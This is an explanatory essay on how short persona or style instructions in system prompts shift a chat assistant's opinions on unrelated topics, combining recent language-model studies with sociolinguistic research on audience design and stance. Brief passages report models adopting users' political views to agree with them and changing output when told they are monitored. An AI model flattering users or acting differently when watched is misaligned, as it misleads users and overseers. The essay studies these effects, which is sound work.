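# How short framing instructions change an assistant's stance across unrelated topics

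## What a framing instruction is and how its wide effects might be explained

A framing instruction is a short text, from one adjective to a paragraph, that tells an AI model who it is, how to speak or whom it is addressing, without mentioning the questions it will be asked. Examples include "You are a patient adviser" and "please be concise". Companies that build products on chat models routinely write such instructions because they are easy to add and they work. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guidance for customers who use its Claude models, recommends setting a role and says that "even a single sentence makes a difference". The effects often extend beyond what the instruction mentions. An instruction about style can change what a model approves of and which subjects it raises, even on questions that have nothing to do with style.

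In an invented example, a resident asks a chat assistant whether the town should close its main street to cars at weekends. Given the line "You are a patient, careful adviser", the assistant answers that such closures often please shoppers but can hurt shops that depend on deliveries, suggests a three-month trial, and asks how disabled residents would reach the pharmacy. Given "You tell it like it is", it answers that the plan is a bad one, that shopkeepers will pay for a councillor's vanity project, and that nobody should expect the local paper to admit it. The difference in tone is expected. But the answers also differ in evaluative commitment, meaning what they approve or reject, even though neither line mentions traffic, councils or newspapers. The first answer cautiously supports the closure, while the second flatly rejects it. The second also leaves out disabled access and brings up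 the honesty of the local press.

### From text prediction to a chat assistant

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. In pre-training, the first stage of development, the developer adjusts the program's internal settings on an enormous collection of books, news, code and forum posts until its predictions come close to what the writers wrote. The result is a base model. It has learned a good deal about characters, because predicting how a text continues often requires guessing what the people in it want, but it has no single character of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda hopes her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a job he is secretly seeking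 himself. A base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, using examples and rewards, until the Assistant replies the way the developer wants. The model still works by continuing a text, but the text is now the script of a conversation. The operator of a product can put a system prompt at the start of that script, and post-training teaches the model to treat it as standing instructions. Framing instructions usually go in this prompt. The model computes every word of an answer from all the text before it, so an instruction about manner is an input to every answer. Nothing in this arrangement limits the instruction to the questions it suits, so the model has to learn when not to apply it.

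The network turns input text into output probabilities by computing many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, compare them under different prompts and change them while the model runs. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), system prompts that encouraged a trait such as flattery strengthened the activation pattern for that trait before the model began its answer.

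### Obedience and spillover

Spillover is a change in behaviour that a framing instruction did not ask for, or on topics it did not mention. If an operator writes "be blunt", the answer is blunt because post-training rewards following instructions, but that doesn't explain why the answer might also treat the press as dishonest. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover for 24 traits in three models. They increased one trait at a time, using a system prompt, worked examples or further training, and scored all the others. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

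Spillover can occur without a model disobeying its instructions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models that a user liked or disliked risk, then posed unrelated everyday choices, such as a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The choice of colour could change with the description of risk. No instruction forbade that, and a person playing a daredevil might also choose the orange case. A more awkward result is that choices still shifted in 37.7 to 76.3 per cent of the test scenarios, depending on the model, when Ren and colleagues added that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter.

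The wide effects of an instruction can be hard to distinguish from obedience to it. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, added "Please be concise in your response" to a prompt and had a second model compare the answers with those given without that sentence. The second model judged the concise answers more expert in only 25.6 per cent of comparisons. Part of this is surely due to brevity itself, because a short answer has less room to show knowledge. Bluntness, however, does not require distrust of newspapers, so if a request to be blunt also produces that distrust, obedience does not explain it. A change that follows less directly from the request is better evidence of what the model links with what.

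### What a fair test needs

A single blunt answer with a jibe at the press is weak evidence that the framing line caused the jibe, because the model might have produced it anyway. A test therefore has to run the same questions without the line. Hunter and colleagues define spillover as a trait's score in the altered model minus its score in the untouched one.

Comparing a framing instruction only with an empty prompt can't show that the instruction's content caused a change, because any added text may affect a model's behavior. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated financial agents with assigned personalities, uses regulatory boilerplate as a placebo. The boilerplate matches the real instructions in length and position but gives no guidance on how to behave. Over 15 paired runs, inserting it at every step produced a small but detectable change (p = 0.041). A framing instruction therefore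 also needs to be compared with a neutral line of equal length.

Neutral instructions are hard to find. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used two baselines, an empty system prompt and "Respond as a helpful AI assistant". They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for 9,493 common words, and tested whether a word's position between "conservative" and "liberal" correlated with its position between "bad" and "good". The correlation was 0.02 under the empty prompt, 0.21 under the assistant prompt, and 0.75 under "Respond as an American liberal Democrat". The political instruction clearly accounted for most of the increase, but an experimenter who compared it only with the empty prompt would have attributed the whole increase to it.

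The test questions must also lie outside the framing line's subject, or simply following the instruction will be mistaken for spillover. Ren and colleagues keep the question and the options the same and change only the description of the user. They check separately that the description still affects choices about risk, because a model that ignored it altogether would also show no spillover. The wording of the questions must stay the same too. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", in otherwise matching questions. The swap reversed which side the model took in 16.9 per cent of pairs for seven open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) and in 4.2 per cent for three closed ones.

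### Three explanations

The sociolinguistic explanation is that a speaker who takes a stance for an imagined audience also adopts a whole way of speaking, because hearers associate that stance with a certain kind of person. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Back in Style*. In their account, stances that a speaker takes repeatedly become a style, and the style creates a persona, a recognisable kind of speaker.

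The training-data explanation is that bluntness and contempt for the press may often come from the same writers in the texts the model learned to predict, so a cue for one makes the other more likely. In the version that Marks and colleagues call persona selection, the model learns many characters in pre-training, then post-training selects and refines one of them, but later context can still shift the model towards another.

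In the mechanistic explanation, directions in the network's activations track traits. If two of these directions partly overlap, a prompt that pushes the activations along one also moves them along the other.

| | Sociolinguistic | Training-data | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does describing the listener work like describing the speaker? | Yes: speakers fit their style to listeners | Yes, where particular writers address particular readers | Predicts nothing |
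| Does the effect exist in base models? | Predicts nothing | Yes: pre-training supplies the associations | Predicts nothing |
| Do voice and values move together? | Yes, where a community links them, though a performer can borrow a voice alone | Yes, as far as they occur together in text | Only where their directions overlap |
| Does the effect persist when the operator removes the line? | Only while the imagined audience stays the same | Yes, while earlier answers remain as clues to who is speaking | Only while the remaining text keeps the activations shifted |
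| Does rewording matter? | Yes, even with the same content, because wording signals social position | Yes, where different writers favour different wordings | Predicts nothing before measurement |

The mechanistic column has the most blanks because the overlap between directions has to be measured before the theory can predict much. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which covers 17 models, reports a correlation of 0.761 between how deeply system prompts changed the internal representations and how much they changed behaviour. Prompts about persona and format changed the representations deeply, while prompts about safety barely changed them.

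The sociolinguistic entry on listeners is based on audience design, the theory that people change style mainly in response to whoever is listening. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) applies the theory to language models and reports that mentioning an audience made their messages longer, while mentioning monitoring made their vocabulary more varied. A listener effect can also come from a habit of agreeing with people, which looks the same from outside as fitting style to an audience. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models a biography of a liberal user, the answers became more liberal, and they suggest that training on human preferences may have taught the models to agree with people.

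Base models provide the best test of the training-data explanation. If a framing line had wide effects only after post-training, associations in ordinary text would be unlikely to be the main cause. Anthropic found that the activation direction separating Assistant-like characters from other characters looks very similar before and after post-training. This gives the explanation some support, but it doesn't show that base and post-trained models respond to framing lines in the same way.

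The evidence on voice and values is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. Given a system prompt, the model took on the identity every time, but its internal representation of which statements are true changed little. Kozlowski and colleagues, by contrast, found that political personas shifted internal representations of truth and morality. The results may differ because the historical personas concerned long-settled errors, while the political ones concerned live controversies.

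*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) tested persistence more directly. It studied an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent's software supplied the persona text at the start of a session but, because of a fault, dropped it from later turns while keeping the conversation. After a persona-rich exchange with a human, the agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions. After a single automated status check, all 10 sessions went wrong in some way, and in eight of them the agent treated Paul as somebody else. With the text present at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. This fits the training-data expectation rather well, since a persona-rich conversation is better evidence that Paul is speaking than a status check is.

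The effect of a framing instruction can fade even when the instruction stays in place. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that as dialogues lengthened, models used less wording typical of their assigned persona and more wording typical of the model without one. Behaviours also differ in how strongly they carry over from earlier turns. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found the strongest carry-over for refusals and the weakest for hallucinations (invented facts).

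*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared three wordings of a line that makes the model a native speaker of some language: a plain statement, one adding that the speaker grew up using the language, and one adding that the speaker currently uses it. All three produced answers that were more tentative and used fewer words about power than answers generated in the language itself. A drop in emotional expressiveness was weaker when the line mentioned current use. Some of the spillover therefore seems to come from the persona and some from the phrasing. *Imperative Interference* (2026) is closer to the sociolinguistic expectation. It treats the choice between a command and a statement of fact as a social act, and it found that the same content had different effects in different languages.

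The three explanations need not conflict on every point. One may describe which features of speech go together, another where the model got the grouping, and the third how the network carries it out. Two of them hold at once in the results of Kozlowski and colleagues. One-line political personas rearranged the relations between concepts inside eight models. The differences between the liberal and conservative arrangements correlated at 0.64, on average, with differences between word associations learned separately from liberal and from conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The activations therefore carry out a pattern that is already present in partisan writing.

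Disagreement remains on narrower points. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of raising a trait differed systematically depending on whether it was raised by a prompt or by training. If persona selection fully explained these effects, the method should hardly matter. They call persona selection "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

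## New Zealand newsreaders and the theory of audience design

Audience design, the theory behind the sociolinguistic explanation, grew out of a study of radio newsreaders, who could neither see nor hear their listeners. Allan Bell, a New Zealand linguist, found this unusually clean case in the 1970s while recording radio news in Auckland for his doctorate. Two stations, YA and ZB, belonged to the same public broadcaster and shared studios and newsreaders. YA was the national station and ZB a local community one, and a survey showed that YA's listeners had higher social status. A newsreader might read a bulletin for YA and later the same day read much the same news for ZB.

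Bell measured several features of pronunciation. The best known is the "t" between vowels, which New Zealanders sometimes voice, so that "writer" sounds like "rider". In New Zealand this sounds informal and a little American. Bell calculated the percentage of these sounds that each newsreader voiced on each station. In *Language style as audience design*, Bell (1984) plots the results for four newsreaders, all of whom voiced the "t" more often on ZB. In a later textbook, *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell describes the shift as considerable and consistent.

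Both stations had the same broadcaster, studio, type of programme and mix of topics, so topic cannot explain the difference. The audience could, but the stations' habits differed too. Newsreaders stayed close to the average for whichever station they were on, which Bell calls a house style. Someone who had learned how ZB sounds would produce the same numbers without thinking about the listeners. A comparison of seven stations gives stronger evidence that the audience matters. The lower the status of a station's listeners, the more often its newsreaders dropped a consonant from a cluster, as in "wes' side", with no exceptions among the seven. The audience probably explains why the house styles differ, whether or not newsreaders think about their listeners as they read.

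The newsreaders read the same news to each audience and changed only their voices, so the study gives no evidence that a new audience changes what a speaker approves of.

### Attention to speech

When Bell was writing, most researchers explained style by the attention people pay to their speech. In *The Isolation of Contextual Styles*, the American linguist William Labov looked for order in the English of New York City, where earlier descriptions had suggested that anyone could say anything. Labov had people talk casually, then read aloud, then read lists of words, and their speech became more formal as they went. He concluded that styles lie on a single scale, with speech becoming more formal as people pay more attention to it.

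This explanation would work only if the newsreaders were systematically more careful on YA than on ZB, even though they were doing the same job in the same studio. Under Labov's own method, both bulletins would count as a single style, reading.

Bell also re-examined the main experiment behind the attention account. The psychologist George Mahl had played white noise through earphones so that people could not hear themselves, and sometimes turned them away from the interviewer. Labov analysed one of these speakers, counting standard pronunciations of the "th" in words like "them". Noise lowered the figure by 13 percentage points and turning away by only 4, which fits the attention account well. Bell then estimated the same percentage for the "th" in words like "thing". Turning away lowered it by 24 points without noise and by 9 with noise. Noise lowered it by 10 points when the speaker faced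 the interviewer but raised it by 5 when he did not.

Bell took this to mean that seeing the listener matters more, on balance, than hearing oneself. One speaker and two sounds with conflicting results are weak evidence for that conclusion. A better argument is that attention can make speech less standard as well as more standard. Some Appalachian speakers, for instance, attend more closely to their speech when they shift into local forms. Bell accepts that attention plays a part, since people do speak more carefully with someone they think is their social superior, but in that case the listener causes the change and attention is only the means.

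### Four kinds of listener

In Bell's own theory, people mostly shift towards ways of speaking that already exist around them. Bell calls this the "style axiom": variation within one person's speech derives from, and echoes, the variation between people. If so, one person's range of styles should be narrower than the gap between social groups. This nearly always held for the roughly 150 features of speech that Bell examined from earlier studies. The most striking exception was Tehran Persian, where social groups differed by at most 17 points on one vowel but speakers shifted by 94 points between styles. Bell suggests that strong norms of deference to other people may be responsible.

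The theory then sorts listeners by their place in the conversation.

| Role | Speaker knows they are there | Accepted as a participant | Spoken to directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No |

Bell predicts that a listener's influence weakens from addressee to auditor to overhearer to eavesdropper. Eavesdroppers have none, because the speaker doesn't know about them. Two sets of recordings allow a comparison of addressees and auditors. Derek Bickerton recorded a speaker of Hawaiian creole known as Sailor, first with a friend and then in an interview. On three grammatical features, Sailor moved an average of 62 points towards standard English when talking to Bickerton. He moved 29 points when Bickerton sat in on a group of Sailor's friends, though that figure is slightly too high because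 Sailor sometimes spoke to Bickerton directly. In a Northern Irish village, Douglas-Cowie recorded two people with an English outsider. On two of the features measured, they shifted by 15 to 32 points when they addressed the outsider and by 0 to 6 when the outsider only listened.

Bell had no such measurements for overhearers. He suggested that each step outwards might halve the effect, but called this pure supposition. The anecdotes conflict. At an inn in Oberwart, Austria, bilinguals switched from Hungarian to German when people at a nearby table asked them to, but Gaelic speakers in a Scottish bar refused a similar request to speak English.

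People can adjust their speech quite finely to the person they are addressing. Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency with clients from six occupational classes. She voiced the "t" between vowels, the same feature that Bell had studied, in 12 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the client's class. Across four features, she moved on average about 55 per cent of the way from her usual speech to that of clients in the three classes below her own. With clients from the two classes above hers, her shifts were small and inconsistent. She could hear her clients and copy them, whereas the newsreaders couldn't hear their listeners.

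### Topics as stand-ins for people

People also change style with the subject. They tend to speak more formally about education and less formally about childhood games, though Bell points out that nothing about the subjects themselves requires this. His explanation is that speakers associate a topic with the people they usually discuss it with, such as a teacher for education or friends for games, and talk as they would to those people. They can do this without being aware of it.

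If topic effects are borrowed from listeners in this way, they should generally be smaller than listener effects. Coupland's travel assistant fits this prediction. Her rate of dropping "h" changed by 25 points when she and her colleagues moved between work and other subjects, and by 32 points across the range of clients. Most of Douglas-Cowie's villagers also shifted more for a new listener than for a new topic, but on three features one villager shifted by 2 to 9 points for the listener and by 19 to 34 for the topic. Bell attributes this to individual variation, which is reasonable for one speaker, but it means the prediction applies to groups and can't be relied on for any particular person.

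John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox tested the theory in 1994 in *Addressee- and Topic-Influenced Style Shift*, which compared interviews of the same African American teenager by different interviewers. Bell reports that both audience and topic strongly influenced the teenager's style. The audience result supports the part of the theory about listeners. The topic result is harder to interpret, because a strong topic effect would also appear if topics had styles of their own, independent of any listener. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whom the speaker associates with each topic and check whether the style matches the way the speaker talks to those people. Bell now lists the claim about topics among the more tentative parts of the theory, with evidence on both sides.

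### Absent groups and imagined listeners

The style shifts described so far are reactions to a situation, which Bell calls responsive shifts. A speaker can also change style to change the situation, which Bell calls an initiative shift. Blom and Gumperz observed both in the Norwegian village of Hemnesberget. Villagers switched from dialect to standard Norwegian when outsiders joined them, but they also switched briefly among themselves to settle an argument by sounding more authoritative. This second use depended on the ordinary pattern, because standard Norwegian could make a speaker sound authoritative only if the villagers already associated it with authority.

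Most initiative shifts are what Bell calls referee design. The speaker talks as if to an absent group, the referees, rather than to the people present. The referees may be the speaker's own group. In one experiment, Welsh people speaking English broadened their Welsh accents after a speaker with an upper-class English accent disparaged the Welsh language. They may also be a group the speaker doesn't belong to, as when British pop singers tried to sound American. Referee design occurs in print too. British newspapers traditionally wrote "the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher", while American ones left out the "the". The *Daily Mirror* never left it out in 1920, but by 1980 it dropped the word 94 per cent of the time.

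Referee design is the part of the theory that best fits an imagined audience, because the speaker is guided by their own idea of a group that isn't there to answer back. Bell notes that the resulting imitation is often inaccurate. Speakers pick a few features that stand out and apply them unevenly, and the British singers sometimes exaggerated them. This rarely matters, because the home audience knows the imitated accent no better than the singer does.

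A framing instruction puts a language model in a somewhat similar position. When an operator writes "You tell it like it is", the model has to work out what such talk is like, although nobody who prefers plain speech has joined the conversation. If the comparison holds, the model may produce a caricature that overuses a few obvious marks of bluntness. The comparison is loose, though, because a model has learned from a great deal of other people's writing, while Bell gives too little contact with the people they were imitating as one of the main reasons for the singers' mistakes.

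The newsreaders are a borderline case between audience design and referee design. YA's newsreaders leaned towards the accent of the BBC rather than that of their listeners, who regarded the BBC accent as the right way to read the news. In 1984 Bell acknowledged that a radio audience resembles a referee group, because it is absent and cannot reply. He still counted most broadcasting as audience design, since the listeners eventually hear what the newsreader says.

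Two other studies that Bell discusses show that a belief about the listener can be enough to change how people speak. In Thailand, Beebe had people talk to two interviewers who were both native speakers of standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. People used more Chinese-influenced vowels with the ethnically Chinese interviewer, who did not use them. They were adjusting to the speech they expected. Labov's survey of New York department stores can be read the same way. Labov questioned the staff in three stores himself, so they all spoke to the same customer, but their use of "r" varied with the store's usual clientele. Bell concludes that in such a brief exchange the staff were speaking to an ideal customer.

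Writers on social media have even less information about their readers. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and received 226 replies from 181 people. Some named friends, and users with large followings often said fans. Others described an ideal reader, such as "a fellow nerd", and Marwick and boyd observe that this reader is often a mirror image of the writer. Few users could have known who was reading, because anyone could view a public account and followers could pass a post on to strangers.

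These are people's own descriptions of what they do, from a sample that was not meant to be representative. Marwick and boyd did not measure whether the wording of posts changed with the imagined reader, but they do report that people avoided many subjects on Twitter because it was public. An imagined audience may therefore affect what people bring up as well as how they sound, which goes beyond the findings of the newsreader study.

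Some users rejected the question and said they wrote for themselves or for nobody. One described tweeting as "pure expression of my heart". Marwick and boyd doubt that anyone can post with no regard for an audience. They think these users valued authenticity and disliked the idea of writing for an audience because it seemed inauthentic. If that is right, speaking one's mind regardless of who is listening is also a style that certain audiences admire.

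Misjudging the audience can hurt a speaker. During the 1976 presidential campaign, Jimmy Carter made some remarks about lust at the end of an interview with *Playboy*. His language suited the interviewer and probably the magazine's readers, but it upset many religious supporters who would never have read the magazine. In Bell's terms, Carter had designed his words for the addressee and the auditors and forgotten the overhearers.

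### Speakers who shape the situation

The main complaint against audience design is that it makes speakers too passive. Coupland, whose travel agency recordings had supplied some of Bell's best evidence, later devoted a chapter of *Style* (2007) to the theory's limits. He argued that it overstates the audience's role and leaves too little room for the speaker's creativity. He also objected that the newsreader study arrives at the audience by ruling out everything else. That objection has some force, because such an argument is weak if it omits a plausible alternative. *Is Sociolinguistics Lacking in Style?* (1999) raises a similar doubt about any explanation that puts style on a single dimension, since factors the researcher chose to ignore may account for the variation.

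Averages can hide shifts in style within a conversation. Natalie Schilling-Estes (2004) studied a single conversation between an African American and a Lumbee Indian and found that their speech grew more alike at some stages and less alike at others. Each speaker had the same listener throughout, but how they wanted to frame the encounter and their relationship changed. Wolfram and Schilling (2015) give the example of a young woman from Northern California who may use her style to present herself as a serious student, a flirtatious date or a caring daughter. A listener may prompt each of these roles, but she can also use the style to establish which role she is taking.

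Bell conceded much of this. He admits that referee design was added in 1984 as a second mechanism for when audience design failed, and that nobody could tell where one stopped and the other began. In his 2001 revision the two always operate together, so that people design their talk for their listeners while positioning themselves towards absent groups. Bell (2016) asks for a theory that combines social structure with the speaker's freedom to act.

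The revision is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test. The original theory predicted by default that speakers would move towards their listeners. If referee design also always applies, a researcher can attribute a move towards the listener to the audience and a move away to some absent group. Bell wrote in 1984 that initiative shifts are "not predictable, but they are interpretable", and the revision extends that difficulty to all speech.

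Bell still holds that a style can call up a group only if people already associate it with that group, so speakers should not shift on features that have no social meaning in their community. Peter Trudgill's interviews in Norwich support this. Trudgill compared his own speech with that of ten people he had interviewed. They differed widely in how often they replaced the "t" in words like "butter" with a catch in the throat, and his own rate followed theirs, ranging from 30 to 98 per cent. They differed just as widely on one vowel, but his pronunciation of it shifted by only about 15 points. Norwich people hardly changed that vowel between casual and careful speech.

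## How one stance suggests a whole kind of speaker

If a style can bring a group to mind only when people already associate the two, the reverse should also happen: people who think they know what kind of person is talking should expect to hear that kind of person's style. Linguists have tested this by playing the same recording to different listeners with different labels for the speaker.

### Labels that change what people hear

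Niedzielski (1999), in *The Effect of Social Information on the Perception of Sociolinguistic Variables*, played recordings of a Detroit woman to 41 residents of the Detroit area. Half the listeners had answer sheets with "Michigan" in red across the top, and the other half had "Canadian". After each sentence, they chose which of six computer-made vowels sounded closest to the woman's vowel in a particular word. Detroiters make fun of Canadians for saying "aboot the hoose", but many white, middle-class Detroiters raise the vowel in "house" in a similar way without noticing.

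For "house", listeners chose the vowel closest to the woman's own 60 per cent of the time under the Canadian label and 11 per cent under the Michigan label. Across all words with this vowel, the figures were 53 and 15 per cent. Niedzielski's statistical test treats 320 answers from 41 people as independent, which overstates the certainty, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. In earlier research, women had described this vowel as Canadian much more often than men, but the label affected both equally, so people can act on an association that they don't report.

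The labels made no significant difference to three other words, "pop", "last" and "close". The woman's "pop" sounded like "pap" to some Californians, but only 5 per cent of the choices in either group matched it. Most listeners reported a standard vowel instead. Detroiters think of their own English as standard, and they apparently had no stereotype of Canadians that made them expect anything else in these words. A label seems to change what people report only where they have different stereotypes of the groups named.

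Hurring, Hay and colleagues (2022) review the experiments that followed in *Social Priming in Speech Perception*. In 2006, Hay, Nolan and Drager repeated the test in New Zealand, with "Australian" or "New Zealander" on the answer sheets. Women who saw "Australian" reported more Australian vowels in words like "fish", although nearly all the listeners said afterwards that the speaker was a New Zealander. So the word might have worked just by bringing Australia to mind. Hay and Drager (2010) tested this idea in *Stuffed toys and speech perception*. The experimenter took either toy kangaroos and koalas or toy kiwis out of a cabinet, pretended not to know why they were there, and left them in view. The results closely resembled those from the written labels.

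Attempts to find such effects elsewhere have had mixed results. A written label changed how German listeners heard a consonant, but a similar test in southern England found only limited evidence. Barnes (2005) told listeners in Edinburgh that a speaker came from either Edinburgh or Glasgow, but the results were inconclusive. Tests with the toys have been less successful. Walker, Szakay and Cox tried them on 40 Australians in *Regional priming in Australian English KIT, DRESS and TRAP vowels* and got results contrary to those from New Zealand. They again failed to reproduce the effect with 75 listeners in *Can kiwis and koalas as cultural primes induce perceptual bias*.

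Hurring and colleagues, including both Hay and Drager, also found a weakness in the task. Listeners have to remember a vowel while they hear several others, so a label could affect their choice without affecting what they heard. The team therefore showed listeners a cartoon kangaroo, kiwi or horse while playing a single word with an ambiguous vowel, such as one between "fizzy" and "fezzy", and asked whether the word was real. A "yes" meant the listener had probably heard "fizzy".

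The evidence for an effect of toys is weaker than the evidence for labels. Hurring and colleagues found no significant effect of the animal in their planned analysis of 119 listeners. They found one only when they changed the analysis to consider the first animal each person had seen. In a second experiment, with 136 listeners, the kangaroo and the kiwi again produced different answers, but on a different set of words. The researchers regard the two experiments together as good evidence. That seems generous, because people who adjust an analysis after seeing the data can often find some effect.

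These labels name places, whereas a framing instruction usually describes a kind of person. D'Onofrio (2015), in *Perceiving Personae*, tested both with one vowel. Some Americans pronounce the vowel in "sack" further back in the mouth, so the word sounds more like "sock". This pronunciation is common in California and is exaggerated in parodies of the Valley Girl, a stereotype of a rich and shallow young woman from the Los Angeles suburbs. It can also sound formal and professional. D'Onofrio told some of her 307 American listeners that a speaker was from California, others that people had described her as a Valley Girl or as a business professional, and others nothing. The listeners then heard recordings that moved from "sack" to "sock", or between a similar pair of words, in nine steps, and said which word they heard at each step. Listeners who expect this pronunciation should accept a more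 "sock"-like sound as "sack".

Only the business professional label had a statistically significant effect across the whole range, reducing "sock" answers by about six percentage points compared with no label. The Valley Girl label had a significant effect only in the half of the range nearest "sock", where it reduced "sock" answers by about eight points. The California label made a clear difference only at the middle step, where 24 per cent of listeners answered "sock", against 44 per cent with no label.

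D'Onofrio concludes that a persona can shape what people hear at least as strongly as a region can, and perhaps more strongly. The results don't establish that a persona has the stronger effect, because the estimated effects of "Valley Girl" and "California" were almost identical over the whole range, and D'Onofrio compared each label with no label rather than with the other. They do show that describing a person's type can be enough to change what people hear. D'Onofrio's dissertation, *Social meaning in linguistic perception*, reports links between this vowel and its social meanings in four kinds of test, including a memory test.

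### From plain speaking to a view of a health agency

All these experiments start from a kind of person and measure the speech that listeners expect. A framing line about manner starts instead from a way of speaking. For example, xAI's July 2025 instructions to its chatbot Grok included "You tell it like it is", which specifies no kind of person and no opinion. Linguists have a theory of how people infer a kind of speaker from such a manner, and it can be used to infer that speaker's likely view of an unrelated matter, such as a public health agency.

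In *The Stance Triangle* (2007), the linguist John Du Bois describes taking a stance as a single act in which people evaluate something, position themselves in relation to it, and align with or against other people. Someone who says "that film was dreadful" to a friend who loved it criticises the film, claims a certain taste and disagrees with the friend. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (2025), Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues found 28 uses of the word "stance" in 19 studies. They distinguish a stance, which is generally a public evaluation, from an attitude, which is generally a private one. A person can therefore take a stance without holding the matching attitude, as a barrister may do in court.

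"Telling it like it is" implies that other people don't. A speaker who adopts this stance treats polite, careful talk as evasive, claims to be honest enough to do without it, and sides with listeners who are tired of it. The phrase mentions neither these listeners nor their opponents, but it is hard to take the stance without having both in mind.

Elinor Ochs's *Indexing Gender* (1992) explains how a stance can suggest an identity. Few features of speech belong only to women or only to men. In Japanese, ending a sentence with "ze" adds coarse force, while "wa" adds gentle force. Because people expect men to be coarser and women gentler, the endings also come to sound masculine and feminine. In Ochs's terms, each ending "indexes," or points to, a stance and, through that stance, an identity.

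In the same way, short sentences, few qualifications and openings such as "let's be honest" index bluntness, and bluntness indexes the many kinds of people known for it, including drill sergeants, surgeons, football coaches and radio hosts. Ochs's account explains how a listener can infer a kind of person from a manner of speaking, but it doesn't determine which kind.

Michael Silverstein's theory of indexical order (2003) describes how associations build on one another. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) gives the example of Americans who say "pop" for a fizzy drink, which is evidence that they come from the Midwest. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of cultural knowledge, and it can remain so even after Midwesterners stop using the word. What people notice can also differ from how they speak. People in Detroit raised the vowel in "house"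 but had noticed it in Canadians rather than in themselves, and their answers in a listening study followed what they had noticed. Similarly, blunt people may hold all sorts of opinions, but the public may still link "telling it like it is" with one sort of public figure.

Penelope Eckert added in *Variation and the indexical field* (2008) that a feature has a field of related meanings, and the situation makes some of them more prominent. A clearly pronounced "t" at the end of a word can sound educated, polite, exasperated or prissy, and it can suggest a schoolteacher, a British person or a "nerd girl". D'Onofrio's vowel can likewise suggest both a Valley Girl and a business professional. Kang and Hovy (2021), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, write that a feature first indexes a group, and then the traits that people stereotypically attribute to that group. Campbell-Kibler (2009) describes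 using such features as an attempted move, which listeners may support or ignore.

Plain speaking is associated with honesty, courage, rudeness and hostility to elites. The instruction "You tell it like it is" would probably suggest a frank doctor if given to a hospital's chatbot, but is more likely to suggest an outspoken commentator if given to a chatbot on a social network full of political argument.

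This commentator is familiar even to people who never listen to one. Asif Agha's *The social life of cultural value* (2003) explains how a way of speaking becomes a recognised register, using Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England, as its main case. Pronunciation guides, novels and popular magazines described the accent and the people who had it, until most of Britain could recognise it even though few people used it. The Valley Girl became familiar in a similar way, through a song by Frank and Moon Unit Zappa and later through television comedy. Talk radio, newspaper columns and parodies have probably done the same for the outspoken commentator. Their audiences learn the typical phrases and targets, such as officials, experts and people who take offence easily.

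A public health agency's staff qualify their advice and sometimes change it, which is the kind of talk the commentator claims to despise. The commentator would therefore probably say that the agency hides the truth or talks down to the public. A blunt nurse, though, might say that the agency is right and that people who ignore it are fools.

The steps differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Step | For people | For language models |
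|---|---|---|
| From the line to blunt wording | Well supported: people can change their style on request | Well supported: post-training rewards following instructions |
| From blunt wording to a stance against polite opinion | Supported by close analysis of conversations, which involves interpretation | Conjecture |
| From the stance to an outspoken commentator | Supported indirectly: Niedzielski and D'Onofrio found the link from a label to expected speech | Conjecture, because the line names no such person |
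| From the commentator to distrust of a health agency | Plausible, but the label experiments measured vowels and not opinions | Partly supported where a prompt names a political persona, otherwise conjecture |

Models learn from written language, which gives some evidence on the middle steps. Kang and Hovy collected 500 short texts and had five people judge each one for 15 aspects of style. They found that some aspects, such as impoliteness and offensiveness, tend to occur together. The judges agreed well about politeness, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but much less about the writer's political views, at 0.32. Many of the texts probably had nothing to do with politics, which would lower the second score. Even so, a sentence or two seems to convey a writer's manner much more clearly than their politics. If a model inferred a political outlook from a request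 for bluntness, it would be making a judgment on which human readers often disagree.

### Whose position the words express

In "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that the word "speaker" can refer to. The animator produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person or body whose position they express. In ordinary conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. But a newsreader may be only the animator of a bulletin that a journalist wrote and the station takes responsibility for.

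Suppose an assistant whose instructions include the line "You tell it like it is" writes that the health agency lies to the public. The model composed and produced the words, but it is hard to identify a principal, the party whose position they express. The operator asked for plain speaking and may have no opinion of the agency. The user may still read the answer as the honest view of the product or the company behind it.

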